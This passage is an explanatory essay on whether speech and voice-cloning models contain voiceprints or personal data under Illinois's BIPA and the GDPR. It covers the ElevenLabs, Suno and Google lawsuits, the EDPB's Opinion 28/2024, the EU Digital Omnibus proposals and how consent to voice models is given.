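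These forms leave very different things behind, although the plaintiffs treat them as legally equivalent. The differences depend heavily on the system, as three common designs show.

| How the model learns whose voice to use | What happens to Nora's podcast in training | What remains of her in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each training speaker | The software adjusts a vector reserved for her | Her vector, unless the developer removes it |
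| A speaker encoder | The encoder computes an embedding from each of her clips | No entry for her, though the developer may have saved the embeddings elsewhere |
| A short clip used as a prompt | The model hears one passage and predicts another | No entry for her, only small adjustments mixed with everyone else's |

The plaintiffs' claim is almost literally true of the first design, because the model contains a list of numbers specific to Nora that an expert could use to make the model speak in her voice. In the second design, training produces a measurement of her voice, but the model need not contain it. The third design has no separate step in which software measures the speaker, so the word "extracts" is harder to defend. ElevenLabs has not published enough about its models for outsiders to tell which design it uses.

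The plaintiffs rely partly on ElevenLabs' own documents. Its privacy notice for Californians says that its technology will "formulate a distinct voice model of your vocal traits", and its privacy policy acknowledges that some laws may treat voice data as biometric. These admissions are useful, but they concern customers who upload their own voices. Cloning a known customer's voice is different from training a base model on the voices of thousands of strangers, even if the two processes share some software. The notice would be much better evidence in a case about Nora's adapter than it is in Amer.

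Developers may also compute embeddings before training begins. Speech collected from the web often has several people talking and no labels, and developers commonly sort it by computing an embedding for each passage and grouping similar ones. The speaker clusters in PatientDesk AI's training data are an example. If ElevenLabs did something similar with podcasts that carried the hosts' names, it had a measurement of each voice and a way to connect it to a person.

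This would be easier for the plaintiffs to prove, since company records could show whether it happened. It would also be enough for a claim under section 15(b). ElevenLabs could be liable for an embedding it deleted the same day, even if no trace of the speaker remained in the model.

### Whether a speaker survives in the weights

The plaintiffs' more ambitious claim is that ElevenLabs cannot delete the voiceprints on request, because they are "encoded in or operationalized through the parameters" of its models. The way training adjusts those parameters makes this hard to prove for any one speaker. In its simplest form, each step of training is

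new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where n is the number of clips in the batch, g₁ to gₙ are the corrections computed from each clip, and η is a small number that controls the size of the step. Nora's clips contribute some of the corrections. But the software averages them with corrections from other people's clips, and each depends on weights that earlier speakers have already changed. Unless the model has a separate vector for her, no block of parameters is Nora's at the end. Her adapter is different because her recordings alone produced all of its changes.

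The amount of audio from each person probably matters too. An hour of Nora's podcast would be 0.0005% of a collection as large as PilotTTS's 200,000 hours. Dorcus has narrated more than two hundred audiobooks, and if each lasts ten hours, her work would make up about 1%. A model might retain something distinctive about Dorcus and nothing detectable about a caller who spoke for twenty seconds. That difference would complicate a class action, which depends on the same answer applying to most members.

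A model with 800 million parameters would have enough room to store the voices of 200,000 training speakers. At 192 numbers per speaker, their embeddings would total 38.4 million numbers, less than 5% of the model's parameter count. But training optimizes a model to predict speech, which it can do by learning how voices vary in general, without storing every voice in its training data.

The available evidence suggests that models imitate voices mostly by using this general knowledge. When Lee, Shin and Lee tested F5-TTS, it copied speakers from its training data no better than speakers it had not trained on. ElevenLabs' product can also clone a customer whose voice was never in the training data, so its ability to imitate Dorcus from a clip would not show that it had trained on her. Neither fact rules out a trace of a speaker's voice in the weights. The F5-TTS test supplied a clip of each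 speaker, and a good clip could hide any small advantage from training.

Membership inference is a more direct test. Models often predict their training data slightly better than similar data they were not trained on. An expert could therefore compare an ElevenLabs model's errors on audiobooks Dorcus recorded before the model's release with its errors on those she recorded afterwards. A consistent gap would be evidence that the company had trained the model on the earlier recordings, if the expert could rule out other explanations, such as a change of microphone or a text that was in the training data through another recording.

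Even a successful test of this kind would not quite prove that the weights contain a voiceprint. The expert has to start with recordings of Dorcus, and learns only whether they were probably in the training data. If the test also gave a positive result for Marin, it would not distinguish the two women. Membership inference could therefore help the plaintiffs show that ElevenLabs used their recordings, which their argument assumes, but BIPA concerns data that can identify a person.

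A model that produced a recognisable imitation of Dorcus's voice without being given a clip, an embedding or an adapter would be better evidence. The plaintiffs' closest allegation is that at least one of ElevenLabs' default voices imitates a plaintiff or class member. They have not yet identified the voice or the person, but expect to do so by comparing recordings and obtaining company records. A match would be strong evidence of copying, but it might not show that the base model's weights contain a voiceprint, because ElevenLabs could be storing each default voice as a separate clip, embedding or set of per-person weights.

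An individual's voiceprint may survive training in a model that has no separate vector for each speaker, but this is unproven and seems least likely for people who contributed only a little audio.

### From holding the model to breaking the law

Even if a plaintiff showed that something of her voice remained in the weights, she would still need to show that it counts as a biometric identifier or biometric information. Loevy & Loevy emphasise that BIPA protects biometric information however a company converts or stores it. That language fits a voice dispersed through a model quite well, but biometric information must also be used to identify someone, and ElevenLabs uses its base models to generate speech. The plaintiffs are therefore better off arguing that the weights contain a voiceprint, which under Delgado only has to be capable of identifying someone. A model with a separate vector for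 each speaker might meet that test, but one that only became slightly better at generating voices like Dorcus's probably would not.

If the weights did qualify as voiceprints, most of BIPA's other duties would apply to them. The plaintiffs allege that ElevenLabs profits from the voiceprints whenever it sells access to its models, because "the biometric data and the product are the same thing." This is a stronger version of the claim that failed in Delgado, where Meta had only used voice data to improve its own services. The disclosure claim is narrower because ordinary customers receive audio and never the weights. The plaintiffs instead allege disclosure to cloud providers, to affiliates and contractors in the Netherlands and Singapore, and to business customers who run the models on their own machines.

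This reading of the statute has awkward results. If a base model is made of voiceprints, section 15(c) would bar a company from selling access to it even if every speaker had signed a release. If the purpose of collecting the voiceprints was to train a model, section 15(a) would require the company to destroy the model as soon as it was finished. The plaintiffs could answer that the purpose includes running the model, but then the company might never have to destroy the data. A judge may well see these results as a reason to doubt that the legislature meant "voiceprint" to include a base model.

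The plaintiffs' claim about poor security is also in tension with their request for a class action. They allege that ElevenLabs keeps no record of which parameters or embeddings came from which person, as evidence that it protects voice data badly. They also allege that the company has logs and speaker identifiers for its training recordings, which a court could use to identify class members. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, and a company could have logs of its recordings without being able to trace parameters back to them. But the less ElevenLabs can connect its data to particular people, the harder it is to argue that the data could identify them.

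The lack of a release is the easiest step to establish. Marin has never had an ElevenLabs account, and the company's published terms apply to its users. ElevenLabs seeks permission for the celebrity voices it licenses, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that it knew how to ask for consent.

### The musicians' suits

Musicians had already made much the same argument about singing. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*, independent artists led by the songwriter David Woulard sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in Illinois in October 2025, and included BIPA claims. A similar group later sued Google over its music generator, Lyria, in *Kogon v. Google*.

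An AI company accused of copying songs can argue fair use, a defence in copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports that Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks biometric claims under BIPA could avoid this defence. However, singers face an additional technical difficulty, because a song mixes the voice with instruments, effects and often other singers. A model can therefore learn to produce convincing vocals without any step that isolates one performer.

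In June, Google (2026) asked Judge Sunil Harjani to dismiss the Kogon suit. It argues that a voiceprint must describe a voice in order to distinguish it from others, and must be able to identify the person. The musicians who sued allege that Google "could not have built" Lyria's vocals without extracting voiceprints. Google replies that they identify no step at which it isolated anyone's voice, and that by their own account it anonymised the recordings, cut them up and mixed them together.

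Google also relies on Magenta RealTime, a related music model whose 800 million parameters anyone can download. It points out that the musicians have not found a voiceprint in them. This criticism is fair, since the complaint asserts that voiceprints must be there and the musicians could have run experiments on the public model. But it is weak evidence that none exist. Nobody can find a voice by reading 800 million numbers, and Magenta RealTime is not the model the musicians are mainly suing over.

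The closest precedent Google offers is Martell v. X Corp., which Harjani himself decided in 2024. X had used a tool called PhotoDNA to compute a "hash", a string of characters representing a photograph. The plaintiff claimed that creating the hash must involve scanning any face in the photograph. Harjani dismissed the claim because a hash could represent the whole photograph without measuring a face. The comparison works reasonably well for Lyria, which can learn from whole songs, but less well for a voice-cloning model, which has to represent how speakers differ. Learning those differences is still not the same as keeping a measurement of a particular speaker.

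Google also argues that a company obtains a voiceprint under BIPA only by taking some active step, and that having material from which it could make one is not enough. Delgado left open a similar question about converting recordings. Google further argues that section 15(c) covers sales of biometric data, not sales of a product developed using such data, and that the musicians have not named anyone who received their voiceprints.

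### Replies to the voice suits, and no ruling yet

Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the journalists' suits in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The compliance company Kaamel summarises their arguments in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*. Both companies first argue that the plaintiffs lack evidence that their recordings were used. Google adds that natural-sounding speech does not show that it made voiceprints, and that the plaintiffs do not allege that anyone would recognise its AI voices as theirs.

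The objection about evidence is serious, partly because companies keep their training data secret. A narrator cannot see a training set, so if judges require her to identify the recordings used before she can demand company records, few people will be able to bring such a case. But if judges require no evidence, anyone with a podcast could sue any speech company. The plaintiffs' best response is probably to focus on the people with the most audio online, though this would shrink the class.

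Using public recordings is not a complete defence, because BIPA has no general exception for published material and, under Zellmer, can protect people who have no relationship with the company. Google has a more specific argument in Kogon, where the musicians uploaded their songs to YouTube and accepted terms that give Google a broad licence to use them. Google made a similar argument about licensed YouTube content in the journalists' case, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026). But a general licence to use a recording may not be the specific written release that BIPA requires for a voiceprint. The argument is weaker still if a broadcaster or publisher uploaded the recording, because the speaker may not have agreed to anything.

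Google also argues in Kogon that federal copyright law overrides the BIPA claim, which it calls a copyright complaint disguised as a privacy one. If this argument succeeded, musicians would lose the advantage Kugler described. It seems strongest where the only wrong is copying a song to train a model. It is weaker where a company has measured someone's voice, because copyright does not protect a voice as such and a person can have a voiceprint without owning any recordings.

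Other defendants dispute the Illinois court's jurisdiction. Suno (2026) asked the court in January to dismiss the musicians' case on that ground or move it elsewhere. According to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* (2025), Udio argues that running a website available nationwide does not let an Illinois court hear claims about how it developed its technology. This defence has already worked in a BIPA suit against Prisma Labs, which allegedly trained an image app on scraped photographs. The judge dismissed that suit for lack of standing and jurisdiction, without deciding whether training violates BIPA (Inside Class Actions, *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear*, 2024).

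A related objection is extraterritoriality. Illinois statutes generally apply only to events that happen mainly in Illinois, and a company may have gathered and processed the recordings elsewhere. The plaintiffs in Amer clearly expect this defence, because they stress that they spoke and recorded in Illinois, that the recordings were publicly labelled as connected with the state, and that ElevenLabs sells its service there. But BIPA regulates what a company does with a voice, and ElevenLabs is based in New York, so the relevant conduct may have happened outside Illinois.

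Earlier BIPA cases on extraterritoriality have gone both ways. Clearview AI argued that it had scraped photographs and built its face database in New York, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground because the answer depended on disputed facts (Inside Class Actions, *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview*, 2022). Google, however, won a dismissal on extraterritoriality. According to Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*, courts may disregard a claimed link to Illinois if it rests only on speculation, which is a risk for plaintiffs who have to plead so much on information and belief.

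As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether training a speech or music model creates voiceprints under BIPA, or whether the finished weights contain them. The first rulings may not settle either question, because a judge could dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction or lack of evidence that the company used the plaintiff's recordings.

### Damages and destroying the models

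The plaintiffs in Amer allege violations of all five subsections of section 15 and ask for separate damages under each. BIPA sets damages at $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, so each person could receive between $5,000 and $25,000.

| People in the class | One subsection, negligent | Five subsections, negligent | Five subsections, intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million |
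| 100,000 | $100 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

The plaintiffs read the law as counting violations of each subsection separately. The five subsections impose different duties, and a company can break one without breaking another, which supports this reading. The plaintiffs also cite Clay v. Union Pacific, but that case was about which suits the 2024 limit on damages covers. A judge also has discretion to award less, and might do so if all five violations came from a single act of training.

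The size of the class is at least as uncertain. Loevy & Loevy estimate that ElevenLabs trained on hundreds of thousands of speakers worldwide, and that the Illinois class numbers in the hundreds of thousands or more. Both estimates can be right only if a remarkably large share of those speakers made their recordings in Illinois. A class of 10,000 seems easier to reconcile with the first estimate, but only ElevenLabs's records could confirm the number.

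Past settlements are a more realistic guide to what people might receive. Meisel reports that Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to settle claims by 330 warehouse workers that it had used their voiceprints to check their identities. This was the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints, and it came to about $909 per worker before legal fees. The workers also had a much simpler case, because they alleged that the company used their voices to identify them.

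The order the plaintiffs want might be more serious for ElevenLabs than the damages. They ask the court to make the company disclose its training sources, destroy the voiceprints, and then destroy or retrain every model that contains them. The request covers all of the company's main speech models, starting with the first, along with any successors trained from them and the products built on them. ElevenLabs would also have to try to recall the weights from business customers and contractors.

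The case for ordering ElevenLabs to destroy its models depends heavily on the claim that the weights contain voiceprints. If the company computed embeddings while preparing its data but the models kept nothing identifiable, a court could order it to delete the embeddings and pay damages without touching the models. If a model has a separate vector for each training speaker, the company could delete the class members' vectors without retraining the whole model, although traces of their voices might remain in the shared parameters. Destroying a whole model would be clearly justified only if it contained voiceprints that the company could not separate from the rest of the model, and voiceprints of that kind are also the hardest to prove.

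## When weights are personal data in European law

In Illinois, a plaintiff has to show that a file is a voiceprint before BIPA protects it. The GDPR covers personal data, a much wider category that includes any information about an identifiable living person. Nora's recording clearly qualifies, and so does an embedding stored under her name. It is less clear whether a trained model's weights do. If they do, a company needs a legal basis for keeping the model, and Nora has rights over it, such as the right to ask what the company holds. If they don't, the GDPR still covers the recordings that go into the model and the speech that comes out, but not the model itself.

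### Models built to imitate one person

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The board answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is guidance for those authorities, who should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate a company, but a court could still disagree with it.

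The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any of the "means reasonably likely to be used". These include means available to outsiders as well as to the controller (the company or person that decides why and how to process the data).

Most AI models make predictions about new people, and the EDPB decided that authorities must assess case by case whether these models are anonymous. Under paragraph 29 of the Opinion, however, a model designed to supply personal data about the people whose data trained it cannot be anonymous, because it necessarily contains information about them. The EDPB's first example is a generative model further trained on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice.

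That describes Nora's adapter almost exactly. The company could object that an adapter is not a generative model because it makes no sound without a base model, but this defence is weak for a company that has both. The EDPB also pointed out that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. The objection is stronger for someone who obtains the adapter but has no access to its base model, although many base models are free to download.

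Taking Nora's name off the file would not help much either, because speech made with the adapter would still sound like her and people who know her could recognise it. The imitation does not have to be good, because the EDPB's account of personal data in models includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. If the company merges the adapter into the base model, paragraph 29 presumably applies to the whole merged model until someone subtracts the adapter.

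Under paragraph 29, Nora would not need experts to show that stored adapters reliably tell speakers apart, which would be the hardest part of an Illinois case. The model's purpose would determine whether its weights are personal data. The paragraph would not apply to a zero-shot service that imitates her from a clip without training any weights on her, but the clip, any embedding of it and the resulting speech would still be her personal data.

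### The test for a base model

For other models, the EDPB set two conditions that must both hold for every person whose data the developer used in training. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The EDPB is concerned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Although the parameters look nothing like the original data, someone may be able to extract information about a person from them. An authority assessing this risk starts with the regulators' 2014 criteria for anonymised datasets and checks whether anyone could single out a person, link records about her or infer information about her. The EDPB says AI models will very likely need a thorough assessment. The authority considers who might try to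 extract data, including people who get hold of the model without permission, what else they know, and how much time and money they would need. Weights that anyone can download need stronger resistance to extraction than a model that only employees can use.

The company has to supply the evidence. It can point to careful selection of sources, filtering, or differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. It can also show how the model performed against known attacks and the amount of training data used per parameter. If the authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. In Amer v. Eleven Labs, by contrast, the plaintiffs have to make allegations about models they cannot inspect.

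Whether the base model behind Nora's adapter would pass depends on its design. A model that keeps a separate vector for each training speaker probably fails, since anyone with the weights could copy Nora's vector and use it to produce her voice. A model that uses a speaker encoder or a short clip stores no such vector. In the F5-TTS experiment, the model copied speakers from its training data no better than other speakers, which suggests that it would be difficult to get Nora's voice out of such a model without supplying a sample of it.

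Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on particular recordings. It matters more under the GDPR than under Illinois law because the fact that a company trained a model on Nora's podcast is itself information about Nora. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks a model should resist. Its reliability is disputed, and one of the papers the EDPB cites argues that it cannot prove a model was trained on someone's data.

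The condition about queries is harder to apply to a zero-shot model. In one passage, the EDPB requires that no output relate to the people in the training data. If Nora is one of those people, a model would fail a literal reading of this requirement as soon as a user uploaded a clip of her and asked for speech in her voice. But the model would do the same for someone who wasn't in the training data, because the information about the voice comes from the clip. It seems more sensible to ask what a user could learn about Nora that the model got from its training.

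Even on that reading, the Opinion's test is strict, because one memorised narrator is enough to stop the whole model from being anonymous. A developer may be able to show that the model retains nothing distinctive about Nora, who contributed one podcast, but it would have to show the same for a narrator with two hundred audiobooks. Such differences between speakers could help a company resist an Illinois class action, but they make anonymity harder to establish under the Opinion.

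### The Hamburg authority's objection

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had published the opposite view of text models. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a large language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR. In its view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself.

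The authority's first reason is that a language model contains no entry for a person such as Mia Müller. The model works with tokens, which are usually shorter than words, so her name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how these fragments tend to follow one another in different contexts. The authority then compared the fragments with what the EU's Court of Justice has accepted as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. In its view, the fragments don't point to a particular person or to something of theirs as those do, whatever tools someone has for analysing the model.

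Researchers have nevertheless made language models reproduce passages of their training data. HmbBfDI doubted that this changes the legal answer. Some matches could be coincidence, and confirming the others usually requires the original training data. Extraction also takes expertise, and deliberately defeating a model's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. Under the court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is unlawful or takes disproportionate effort. In one research project the queries cost $200, but the authority noted that this figure left out the researchers' time and skill, and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

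This argument about effort is weakest for the company that trained the model, which has the training data and can lawfully test its own system. The claim that models hold only general patterns is also hard to reconcile with verbatim copying. Germany's federal data protection commissioner accepts that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). A model can contain some of its training data even though, as the Hamburg authority rightly says, no key restores the whole set.

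The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position. It argued that a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that appeared often enough in training for the model to memorise them, and that a prompt gives access to them. This view seems closest to the technical evidence, and it fits the EDPB's decision to judge models case by case.

The Hamburg paper covers only language models, though some of its reasoning carries over to speech. Many speech models also break recordings into tokens, using the same codebook for every speaker. But HmbBfDI's argument also depends on the claim that training blends so many people's data that references to individuals disappear. Nora's adapter is trained only on her recordings, and the company stores it under an identifier so that a customer can request her voice. The adapter therefore has the "targeted association" with a person that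 HmbBfDI found missing in language models. Someone could accept the Hamburg paper's view of language models and still agree with paragraph 29.

### Whether a voice model is special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special category data, which includes some biometric data and data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In paragraph 17 of the Opinion, the EDPB excluded these rules from its analysis. Its conclusion that a voice model is personal data therefore doesn't settle whether Article 9 applies.

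Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that "allow or confirm" their unique identification. Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies. Because the definition depends on whether the data can identify someone, while the prohibition depends on the purpose of the processing, data can be biometric without being special category data.

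An adapter comes from technical processing of Nora's voice, so it easily meets the first part of the definition. It is unsettled whether the adapter allows her to be uniquely identified, as is much the same question under BIPA.

Even if the adapter is biometric data, it arguably falls outside Article 9 because the company uses it to produce speech, not to identify anyone. A customer who types a sentence and chooses Nora's voice already knows whose voice it is. The structure of the law supports this reading. Article 4(14) already requires that biometric data be capable of identifying someone, so Article 9's words about purpose would add nothing if capability were enough there too. Judges in Illinois refused to read a requirement of actual identification into BIPA's definition of an identifier, but Article 9 has a purpose requirement in its text.

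The opposing argument is that a model built to imitate a person does have identification as its purpose. Its developer measures success by how closely the output matches that person, often with the same kind of encoder as identity checks. Customers pay because listeners will recognise the voice. A leak of the file would also put Nora at serious risk, since she cannot change her voice and a clone might pass a bank's voice check. The Court of Justice tends to read Article 9 broadly. In OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija (2022), it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly, for instance through a partner's name.

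The narrower reading seems better for an adapter that a company uses only to generate speech. The 2022 case concerned data that reveal a sensitive fact, and that part of Article 9 doesn't have the purpose condition that applies to biometric data. Making listeners think of Nora also differs from identifying her, because a listener who concludes that she is speaking is mistaken. Still, no part of this argument is certain enough for a company to rely on comfortably, particularly because the harm from a leaked voice model resembles the harm that biometric rules exist to prevent.

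Whether Article 9 applies can also change with use. If the company later runs Nora's adapter against recordings of unknown callers to find out whether she is among them, Article 9 applies because the purpose is identification, even though the file is the same. PatientDesk AI's check that a customer is the person in the recordings falls under Article 9 for the same reason.

Sorting scraped speech by speaker is harder to classify, because the developer may never learn the speakers' names. In its 2019 guidelines on video surveillance, the European Data Protection Board treated recognising a returning visitor as unique identification. By analogy, grouping all of one person's clips together might also be unique identification.

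A voice model can also be sensitive because of what it reveals about health. If someone with motor neurone disease has a model made after her speech has begun to change, the model may reflect her illness. Even her use of a service for people losing their speech suggests a diagnosis. Article 9 covers health data even when the purpose is not to identify anyone.

| | Personal data | Biometric data under Article 4(14) | Special category data under Article 9 |
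|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Yes | Not without further technical processing | Only if someone runs speaker recognition on it, or if it reveals something sensitive |
| Speaker embedding | Yes, if someone can link it to her | Probably | Yes in an identity check; probably not if it only steers a speech model |
| Per-person weights | Yes, under paragraph 29 | Arguable | Probably not while the company only generates speech |
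| Base model | Depends on the two conditions | Probably not, unless it has a vector for her | Probably not on account of her voice |

To process ordinary personal data, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as carrying out a contract with the person or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. For special category data, it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, and explicit consent is usually the only realistic one for a commercial voice service. This adds little difficulty for Nora's adapter, because she is a willing customer and the company can ask for her consent.

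It is much greater for the developer of a base model, who cannot easily ask thousands of strangers. There is an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. But in Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice stressed that the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data in question public. Nora chose to publish what she said when she appeared on a podcast, but it is doubtful that she also chose to publish a measurement of her voice.

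The same judgment creates a problem for base models whether or not voices themselves count as sensitive data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, Article 9 applies to the whole set. Any large collection of podcasts will contain people talking about their illnesses, faith or politics.

### Cloning a relative's voice at home

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". If Nora's son uses his own computer to train an adapter on old family videos so that his children can hear her read bedtime stories, the GDPR doesn't require him to have a legal basis, or to get her consent even if the model is special category data. Nora would have no GDPR rights against him. BIPA has no equivalent exemption and covers individuals, so in Illinois he might need a written release from her.

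The household exemption ends when the activity reaches beyond private life. In Lindqvist (2003), the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a woman who had posted information about fellow church volunteers on a public web page. In Ryneš (2014), it refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street. The GDPR would apply to the son if he posted the stories publicly or sold them, and very likely also if he used the clone to telephone his mother's bank.

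Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read it, the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for personal processing. If he uploads the videos to a cloning service, he may be exempt, but the service is not, and it must comply with the GDPR when it handles the data of a woman who never signed up. If Nora had died, the GDPR would not protect her voice, though member states can make their own rules about data on the dead.

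### The Digital Omnibus

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its amendments to the AI Act are in force, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The Council, which represents member state governments, agreed its position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026.

The Commission wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that the same file could be personal data for one organisation but not for another, depending on whether each could identify the person. The Council kept the current definition. Its presidency explained in a June 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, that the Commission's approach would make the law dependent on each organisation's capabilities and harder to enforce. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports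 that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had also opposed the change.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that dropped the Commission's new definition. Commentators who had supported the definition complained in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was about to deliver less reform and a stronger EDPB.

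A new Article 25a keeps part of the Commission's idea for pseudonymised data, which is data with names and other direct identifiers removed. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), such data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the people it describes. If that party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. The GDPR would still cover companies that process data on another company's behalf, so a cloud provider hosting adapters for a voice service could not use the exception.

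A buyer who received adapters labelled only with numbers might argue that they are not personal data. But voices are hard to pseudonymise because the buyer wants the same features that identify the person. The buyer could generate speech with Nora's adapter and search for a match among public recordings. The clone-matching test with 65 freelance speakers suggests that such a search would often point to the wrong person, so the buyer's argument would have some chance of succeeding.

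The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, which means confirming that someone is who she claims to be. It would apply where the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under the person's sole control. A phone that unlocks using its owner's voice embedding, stored on the phone, fits this well. PatientDesk AI's check would probably not fit, since it runs on the company's systems. The exception would not cover models that imitate people. White reports that the Council's position would allow biometric verification with new safeguards. Airlines think the sole control requirement is too strict. In *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for the airlines' trade association, Cairney and Jouannin argue that passengers would have to give permission again at each stage of an airport journey.

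Another new exception covers sensitive data in AI training. In the Council's version, as KIberblick describes it, the exception applies only when such data are an incidental remnant in data collected for other reasons. A company that finds sensitive data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would help the developer of a base model trained on podcasts in which guests happen to mention an illness. It would help much less if a court decided that voice measurements themselves fall under Article 9, because developers of speech models collect voices on purpose.

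The most disputed change is a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Many already do, but the legal basis has been contested. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". His organisation argues that the article would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as overriding, even for people who have never been its customers, and dismisses the added safeguards as duties that companies already have.

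KIberblick reads the text more mildly. It says companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. This seems the more natural reading, but noyb's concern is not far-fetched. In June, four months before the Council of the EU adopted an article on AI and legitimate interest, its presidency had rejected one, partly because courts might take it to create a special regime and prejudge the balancing test.

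The article would make it legally safer for developers to train speech models on podcasts without asking the speakers. People could still object, but Nora could do so only if she found out that a company had used her podcast.

According to noyb, Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political groups still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament will then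 negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The current GDPR applies until they agree.

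## What counts as consent to a voice model

The EU's proposed article on legitimate interest would make it easier for developers to train on voices without consent. Companies that model one person's voice usually do ask for consent, but BIPA and the GDPR define valid consent differently, so a form that satisfies one law can fail to satisfy the other.

### What the two laws require

BIPA requires a company to give written notice of the purpose and period, and then to obtain a written release. Since August 2024 the release can be an electronic signature, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record to sign it. A click would therefore count, and a recording of Nora reading out her agreement apparently would too, provided the company had already given her the written notice.

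Under the GDPR, a company doesn't always need consent. If Nora's adapter is not special category data, the company could rely on its contract with her instead. It can't do that if the customer is someone else, such as a publisher that uploads her audiobooks, because Nora is not a party to the publisher's contract.

When a company relies on Nora's consent, the consent is valid only if she gives it freely, for a specific purpose, and knowing at least who will use her data and why. She must also do something to show that she agrees. For special category data, her consent must be explicit, for example a signed statement that mentions the measurement of her voice.

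| | Written release under BIPA | Consent under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| When a company needs it | Before it collects any biometric identifier | When it has no other legal basis, or no other exception under Article 9 |
| Form | Written consent or an electronic signature | A statement or clear affirmative act; an express statement for special category data |
| How long the company will keep the data | The notice must state it | The company must state the period, or how it will decide |
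| Pressure to agree | An employer may make a release a condition of employment | Consent is invalid if the person has no real choice |
| Changing one's mind | BIPA gives no right to withdraw | The person can withdraw at any time, as easily as she agreed |

If a call centre tells its staff to have their voices cloned or find another job, their signed consent can still be a valid release in Illinois. It would probably be invalid in Europe, where regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

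The wording of the notice also matters more in Illinois because people there have no right to withdraw consent. Nora could close her account and argue that the company has now satisfied its purpose and must destroy her voiceprint. That argument is good if the stated purpose was to make a voice for her own use, but much weaker if the notice included "providing voice services to our clients".

### Recording, cloning and training

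Nora might agree to let a company record her, clone her voice, or use the recording to train its base model. She could sensibly agree to one of these and refuse the next.

When Nora agrees to a recording, she knows roughly what other people will hear because she chooses the words, but a clone of her voice lets others choose them. A narrator may be happy to sell ten hours of finished audio but not a file that can read out any book, or an advertisement for a politician she dislikes. In Lehrman v. Lovo, two voice actors allege that a company turned recordings they had sold for limited uses into commercial clones. Training a base model on Nora's speech is different again, because it improves a product that speaks in other people's voices. She may never hear the result, and she may lose work to it.

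The three uses also last for different lengths of time, so a notice that gives one purpose and one period can't describe them all accurately.

| | What Nora would be agreeing to | How long the company needs it | If she changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Storage of three minutes of her speech | Until training is finished, or a few days longer | The company can delete the file |
| Speaker embedding | A measurement of her voice, to check her identity or to steer a speech model | Seconds for a single check, longer to recognise her when she returns | The company can delete the numbers |
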